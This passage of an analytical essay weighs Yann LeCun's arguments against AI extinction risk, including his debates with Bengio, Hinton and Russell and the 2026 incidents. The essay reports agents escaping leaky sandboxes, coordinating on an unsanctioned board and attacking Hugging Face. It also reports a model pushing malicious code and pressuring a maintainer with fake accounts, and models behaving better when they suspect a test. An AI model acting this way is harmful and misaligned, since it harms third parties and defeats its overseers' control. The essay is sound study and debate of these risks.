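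Mowshowitz ended by promising not to write about LeCun again unless LeCun's views changed substantially or his actions came to matter far more. Nobody has time to answer everyone, but deciding that an opponent is in bad faith and no longer covering him is close to what Mowshowitz accuses LeCun of doing.

### October 2023: Bengio

In an October 2023 Facebook post, LeCun called on the "silent majority" of AI scientists and engineers to speak up. He described them as people who reject the extinction scenarios, or who "believe we have agency" over how AI turns out, and who see open-source AI as the best way to make it reliable and safe. He was appealing to testimony, on the reasoning that if most experts are unworried, the public should hear from them.

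The "or" makes his majority much larger than it sounds. Someone who thinks AI could well kill everyone, but that people can prevent it, also believes "we have agency". Yoshua Bengio nearly qualified, since he agreed in his reply that people have agency and said he had supported open source all his adult life.

Bengio wrote that the question was about prudence, not belief in particular scenarios, and that neither LeCun nor anyone else had given him a "rational and credible argument" that we would be safe with powerful AIs that don't share our aims. He added that even with a method for making AI safe, people could still misuse AI or build unsafe AI on purpose. He compared giving away the most powerful models to letting everyone own a machine gun. He also estimated that the world was spending 50 to 100 times as much on making AI more capable as on safety and governance.

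According to VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio clash*, LeCun replied that researchers should design AI to be safe instead of imagining catastrophes, that a lot of money was already going into making AI safe and reliable, and that AI isn't like a weapon because it is meant to enhance human intelligence. He and Bengio may have meant different kinds of spending, because a company that stops its chatbot making mistakes is spending on reliability without doing anything about extinction. On weapons, LeCun talked about what AI is designed for, while Bengio was worried about what people could do with it. Jason Eisner, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University and Microsoft, agreed with Bengio on this.

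LeCun's recommendation to design for safety is sensible, but it isn't the argument Bengio asked for, because Bengio's complaint was that nobody knew how to do it. LeCun came closer to answering him that November, in a post addressed to nobody in particular. He called it a "weird doomer argument" to say that society shouldn't deploy a technology because the speaker doesn't fully understand it and believes that no one else does either. He has a point, since people flew in aeroplanes long before anyone fully understood them, and a demand for complete understanding would have stopped many useful inventions. But he left out the size of the possible harm, and not understanding a machine matters more if its failure could kill everyone instead of just the people on board.

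Bengio repeated his point in early November, in Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023). He said that LeCun and others were claiming there was no problem, "but he doesn't know". Bengio readily admits that he doesn't know either. That uncertainty is enough to support his case for caution, but LeCun would need an argument that the danger is very small to justify his confidence.

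Neither man used the word "cult" in this exchange or questioned the other's motives. The exchange is also much more useful to a reader than the one with Yudkowsky.

Hinton did appeal to other experts' opinions. He wrote that LeCun thinks the risk of an AI takeover is tiny, and so must be giving a lot of weight to his own opinion and hardly any to "many other equally qualified experts". Benzinga's *AI Godfathers Quarrel Over the Risk of AI Taking Over Humanity Again* reports LeCun's reply that Hinton and those other experts were starting from mistaken assumptions.

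That is a legitimate answer from someone who has examined the assumptions. An expert who has found a mistake in a proof doesn't have to defer to colleagues who missed it. But an expert who disagrees with several equally good ones should consider that the mistake may be his own, and be less certain even if he can't find it. LeCun also can't easily refuse to weigh the opinions of worried experts while asking the public to weigh those of a silent majority.

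### LeCun's salary

LeCun's critics also explain his opinions by his circumstances. When he dismissed the threat from AI in October 2024, PC Gamer said in its headline that this was the attitude to expect "from any company with so much skin in the AI game". Readers of the April transcript quoted the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make a man understand something he is paid not to understand. One guessed that LeCun wrote his posts assuming that Meta's personnel department read them all. Another suggested pressing Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to replace LeCun.

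In the comments on the LessWrong post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, one person described a kind of information war. This commenter said that Meta benefited from steering clear of AI safety, and that anyone who refuted LeCun should expect the other side to spend heavily on new counterarguments aimed at policymakers. Another commenter replied that this was mostly wrong about LeCun.

Criticism of LeCun's motives is ad hominem in the same sense as his cult comparison. Meta's interest in AI is a reason to give less weight to his word, but it can't show that his argument about intelligence and dominance is wrong. Critics who stop at his salary assume he is wrong without showing it, an error C. S. Lewis called Bulverism.

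LeCun conceded part of the charge in 2023, telling TIME, "There's no question working at Meta colors my opinion, to some extent." But he said the job had also shown him "how sausages are made", and that the motives he saw inside the company weren't the ones outsiders imagined. He rejected the idea that nobody could work there and be ethical. He deserves credit for the concession, but his account of the company's motives is still an employee's testimony.

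There are better reasons to doubt that LeCun's job at Meta explains his views. One LessWrong reader pointed out that an employee who couldn't say what he thought could have kept quiet, and that no employer was likely to require so many hours of arguing on Twitter. LeCun has since left Meta, and in October 2026 he still said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction. This counts against the theory that he was repeating Meta's position, though not conclusively, because he now runs his own AI company.

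A financial stake in AI is also little help in deciding whether alarm or calm is justified if it can explain both equally well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had at least as much money at stake as Meta in 2023, and their leaders were warning about extinction. LeCun explained these warnings as an attempt to get rules that would shut out competitors. In the TIME interview, he also attributed fears of AI-made pathogens and cyberattacks to people "in the business of being paranoid". Hinton's testimony is stronger because he gave up his job at Google to speak freely, but people have also made sacrifices for false beliefs.

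Bengio handles psychology more carefully. In an essay on his website, he asks how colleagues who are generally rational and share humanist values can disagree so strongly about the risks. Part of his answer is that doubt is emotionally hard for people who have built a career and an identity around AI. He offers this as a description of himself, though it could easily describe LeCun too, and concludes that everyone in the argument should be humbler.

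### Environmental warnings

Some good warnings also sound like religion, so the resemblance isn't enough to discredit a warning. A student of philosophy and religion argued on the EA Forum that predictions of an AI apocalypse resemble Christian ones and that climate predictions don't, so effective altruists should give climate change a higher priority than AI. A reader who had worked on climate for almost ten years found this odd. He replied that environmentalism also has a strong apocalyptic streak, and that scholars such as the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had compared parts of it with religious sects.

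The student answered that climate science doesn't promise a virtual heaven, and that its predictions keep coming true. The essay cites a review of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000. All of them correctly predicted warming, and ten also got the rate about right. That record is an excellent reason to trust climate scientists, but it has nothing to do with religion and would be just as good a reason if they all used religious language.

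The reader pointed out that the comparison was uneven. Climate models had made correct intermediate predictions, such as the rate of warming, but many intermediate predictions about the speed of AI progress had also come true. The final catastrophe had not happened in either field. The essay's evidence on AI was the field's history of broken promises, including a Japanese project that began in 1981, cost $850 million and ended in 1992 with little to show for it. AI's progress since then has made that history a poor guide.

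LeCun has also made a better version of this argument without the comparison to religion. In autumn 2023 he wrote that "knee-jerk panics" about new technology were nothing new, even among scientists calling for bans. A long run of false alarms is a fair reason to give the next alarm a low starting probability, perhaps the 5 percent of the earlier example. Every past prediction of human extinction has been wrong, but that record is less informative than it looks, because nobody would have survived to record a correct one.

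## Whether LeCun has answered the arguments about AI

To show that AI doomerism is mistaken, LeCun has to find a fault in an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. People will build AI systems that are more capable than they are and that pursue goals.
2. Whatever its goal, an AI is more likely to achieve it if it has power and nobody switches it off.
3. Nobody knows how to reliably give an AI goals that stay harmless once it can pursue them in ways its makers never thought of.
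4. People may be unable to correct a mistake in the goals of a system smarter than they are, because the system would have a reason to stop them.

These arguments don't require an AI to hate people. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports Hinton's recent version, in which an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people".

LeCun accepts the starting point of the argument but disagrees with the rest. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, a 2023 conversation with the computer scientist Andrew Ng, he said there was "no question" in his mind that machines would equal or surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, some time in the next few decades. The machines he wants to build also pursue objectives.

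### The wish to dominate

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article in Scientific American, that people confuse intelligence with a drive for dominance. Some animals evolved that drive because it helped them survive and breed. AI didn't evolve, so it will have the drive only if somebody puts it there. LeCun's favourite example is the orangutan, which is clever and mostly solitary and has no interest in dominating others. The example isn't perfect, since the article mentions that male orangutans sometimes fight over females. But the general point is right, and a good answer to anyone who thinks that clever things are naturally ambitious.

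The article doesn't address power as a means to something else. When LeCun shared it on Facebook, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, replied with the case of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a person will switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. The robot gets the coffee 99 percent of the time if it leaves the person alone, and every time if it presses the button. With no other goal, it will press the button, even without hatred or a survival instinct. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange.

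LeCun answered that a coffee-fetching robot's interest in its own survival disappears once it has delivered the coffee. This is true, but the robot could harm someone in its way before then, and many useful jobs, such as running a power grid, never end. Zador thought that killing people was a poor strategy because they would retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot could instead put a forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.

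The AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, later complained that both sides had missed the real question, which is how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy for an AI, or one that it learns in training, given what we can guess about its goals. The example of one imaginary robot can't answer that, but it does show that an AI could be dangerous without wanting to dominate, so LeCun needs another reason to think AI will be safe.

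### Guardrails

His other reason is that people will build in safeguards. This is easy in the coffee example, because the robot will leave a person alone if it loses more by disabling them than it gains from the extra 1 percent. LeCun told TIME that designers can hard-wire such guardrails so that a system cannot produce anything that violates them. He thought choosing the guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws for people, and less difficult than others had claimed.

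But a penalty for disabling people doesn't stop the robot from locking the door or lying about where it is going. Richard Mallah, who also took part in the 2019 debate, said there were too many such exceptions to write them all in, and that companies had strong reasons to sell AI before making it safe.

LeCun answered that people can change an objective when it causes trouble. He said Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought this proved his own point, because a company full of clever people had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. Both were right about Facebook, which made the mistake and then corrected it, but its ranking software could not resist the correction.

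The most detailed criticism of LeCun's plan is by Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works full-time on the problem of giving AI good motives. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) examines the paper in which LeCun sketches the AI he hopes to build. The AI's behaviour depends on a part called the Intrinsic Cost module, which scores every situation for discomfort. The AI acts to keep that score low over the long run. LeCun suggests that the score could depend on hunger, pain, curiosity and social feelings, such as enjoying people's praise and disliking their pain.

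Byrnes argues that hunger alone would cause trouble, because an AI that dislikes a low battery and suspects that people might not recharge it has a reason to get control of its own power supply. The social feelings are meant to prevent this, but LeCun describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they would work. In his version, people rate video clips for how happy and grateful the humans in them look, and a neural network learns to copy the ratings. An AI could then score highly by strapping people into beds on heroin drips, where they would thank it for keeping the drips running.

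The network learns from clips of ordinary scenes that people have rated, but it then has to score any plan the AI generates, including kinds that nobody has rated. An AI searching for the plan with the best score will also find plans that the network scores wrongly. Byrnes admits that LeCun may have had a better method in mind. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to the design that might meet his objections. This gives some support to LeCun's belief that engineers can solve the problem, though the support would be much stronger if the original design hadn't needed the changes.

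LeCun's paper is also in tension with what he told Russell in 2019, that only incompetent designers would leave themselves no way to add new terms to an AI's objective. The paper makes the Intrinsic Cost module immutable, closed to learning and to outside modification, so that the AI won't drift towards bad behaviour. That also keeps people from repairing the module if it's wrong. Other parts of the design can learn and adjust, so this isn't a flat contradiction. But LeCun needs an objective that people can change and the AI can't, and he hasn't explained how to build one.

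In *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, from 2024, LeCun was more modest than he had been with TIME. He said that designing guardrails would not be simple, that no mathematical proof would show a system to be safe, and that engineers would correct the guardrails whenever an AI did something unexpected. This is a reasonable forecast. In making it, he concedes that nobody can yet set an AI's goals reliably, so his case depends on people being able to correct their mistakes.

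### Corporations

LeCun thinks societies already have plenty of practice at controlling superhuman entities. He calls corporations and governments superhuman, and says that societies have used laws to make them behave for millennia. The counterexample his critics cite most is the East India Company, a corporation with a royal charter that raised its own armies and conquered much of India. The British government did take over the company's territories in 1858, about a century after the company's first big conquests, but it could do so only because it was still stronger than the company.

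LeCun admitted in the 2019 debate that control of corporations and governments sometimes fails, and called this "a considerably more immediate existential threat than AI". This is an odd admission, because he was recommending the same method of control for AI. He argued more convincingly that AI should be easier to control than a company, because people can rewrite a program's objective directly but can influence a company only through things like fines. Bengio agreed that this was an advantage, but worried that mistakes would do more harm, and leave less time to react, as the systems became more powerful.

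### Jet engines

LeCun has compared AI safety to the safety of jet engines for years. In June 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted him saying that worrying about human-level AI was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. In June 2026 he used the comparison to argue against an AI treaty proposed by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. That October he said in Seoul that developing AI would be safer than building jets, given proper safety standards, according to 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

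LeCun made this argument most fully to Fridman. He said that nobody discovered a general principle that makes turbojets safe, and that engine makers have no separate group for turbojet safety because a better engine is also a safer one. Engineers refined the design for decades until it became extraordinarily reliable.

This is mostly fair as history, but engineers learned a great deal from the engines and aircraft that failed. When TIME published LeCun's comparison, its editors inserted a note that this trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. After a crash, investigators could study the wreck and engineers could fix the remaining planes. That method doesn't work for a failure that kills everyone, or one that leaves an AI able to prevent the repair.

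LeCun replies that such a failure won't happen. He told Fridman it was "ridiculous" to think that we will die if we get AI slightly wrong. He expects people to build machines about as smart as a cat or a parrot first, and to improve the guardrails as the machines get smarter. He also says that if one AI goes rogue, others will stop it, which he described as "my smart AI police against your rogue AI".

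The gradual approach works if the early failures resemble the later ones. A jet engine runs the same way on a test stand whether or not anyone is watching, but a clever enough AI might behave well until it no longer had to. Bengio pointed out in 2019 that the AI police could have faulty goals too. LeCun answered that they would have jurisdiction only over other AIs, which makes them less frightening but not more reliable.

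### Whether it is too early to worry

LeCun has often said that we can't make human-level AI safe until somebody has a plausible design for it. Until then, he says, we are arguing about "the sex of angels". He asked Ng how anyone could design seat belts for a car that didn't exist.

This argument is about timing. In an early version, LeCun said that any AI apocalypse was at least a few decades away. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied that this was probably right and that he and Nick Bostrom had been saying the same thing all along. The distance of a danger may be a good reason to work on something else first, but it doesn't remove the danger. Byrnes adds that some problems have to be addressed before the design. He thinks a scientist who proposed to breed a new intelligent species shouldn't treat whether it would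 care about people as a detail to settle later.

LeCun also rejects a hard takeoff, meaning a jump from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within days or months, too fast for people to correct problems. In 2023 he called it "utterly impossible". One LessWrong reader also thought Yudkowsky's fastest version was crazy, but gave a takeoff lasting months a better than 10 percent chance. If LeCun is right, the most alarming version of the argument fails and people will have much more warning, though they could still waste it. Bengio's worry about increasingly powerful systems and increasingly serious mistakes doesn't depend on a sudden jump.

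### His forecasts about language models

LeCun's claim that there was no design to make safe depended on his certainty that large language models were not the design for human-level AI. He told TIME that they were "an off-ramp" on the highway towards truly intelligent machines. In 2024 he told Fridman that they couldn't really reason and "certainly can't plan", and that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much longer.

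One of his reasons was that a language model's errors accumulate. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has some chance of taking it off course. If that chance is always *e*, and the errors are independent, the chance of still being on course after *n* tokens is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 37 percent after 1,000 tokens and less than one in 20,000 after 10,000 tokens. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption", and it turned out to be the argument's weak point, because models can detect a mistake and go back.

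He also argued that a model spends the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question is. But he added that the total grows with the length of the answer. Newer models get around the problem by writing out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and writing more when a question is harder.

By late 2026 these forecasts looked bad. In October, Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which refuted a central hypothesis of computer science about how hard certain logic problems are. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

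LeCun said in Seoul that, except in mathematics and software development, current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated. Those are two large exceptions, and it is hard to do either without reasoning and planning. He can fairly say that today's systems do more than predict text, and that he expected future ones to plan their answers. But he also expected their blueprint to be "extremely different" from that of the language models of 2024, and the leading systems are still built on models that predict text.

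Some of his doubts have held up better. A proof about logic problems is little evidence of whether a robot can clear a dinner table, one of his usual examples. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) that two strong models, given thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, failed to match a training method people had recently invented. The better model achieved 15 percent of that method's gain. Capacity quotes LeCun's reminder that AI researchers have often been too optimistic about when machines will overtake people. That is true, but he has lately been too pessimistic about language models.

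The mistake matters for safety because LeCun designed his guardrails for objective-driven AI, not for language models. When Fridman asked him about the doomers, he said that people who call language models uncontrollable are "right", and that his own objective-driven systems would be controllable. If language models become dangerously capable before his systems exist, his plan doesn't cover them. In Seoul he said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. But he had told Fridman that fine-tuning covers only the questions people usually ask, and that anyone can break a model by asking a question that is unusual enough.

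### The rogue agents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that this and other unsanctioned actions had spooked many researchers at the labs. According to Constantin, LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable".

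LeCun is right about the sandboxes. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its August 2026 investigation that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Better containment would have stopped them. METR found no plot against humanity, and the agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

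But nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Breaking into another company's computers looked useful for the task they had been given. Russell's coffee robot also does exactly what its owner asked, so LeCun's description of the agents fits the argument he was trying to dismiss. The incident also casts doubt on his AI police, because hundreds of agents attacked together, although agents built specifically to catch others might have behaved differently.

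In a test that the UK AI Security Institute ran the same month, the testers deliberately left internet access on and cyber safeguards off, so a leaky sandbox doesn't explain what happened. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reported that in replays the model attacked just as often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person. Asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. A guardrail has to affect what an AI does, and knowing that the attack was harmful didn't stop the model from carrying it out.

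Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, as LeCun's theory of gradual refinement predicts. They also wrote more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may be limited to situations that look like tests.

The aftermath has gone partly as LeCun would hope. The failures were survivable, and companies changed their methods. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. But people could still switch these systems off, so the failures can't show what would happen with a system that people couldn't switch off.

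The incidents also count against LeCun's trust in the people building AI. In 2019 he told Russell that the danger was relevant only in "a fantasy world" where people were smart enough to build superintelligent machines but stupid enough to leave out the safeguards. Seven years later he told Forlini that many AI labs lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.
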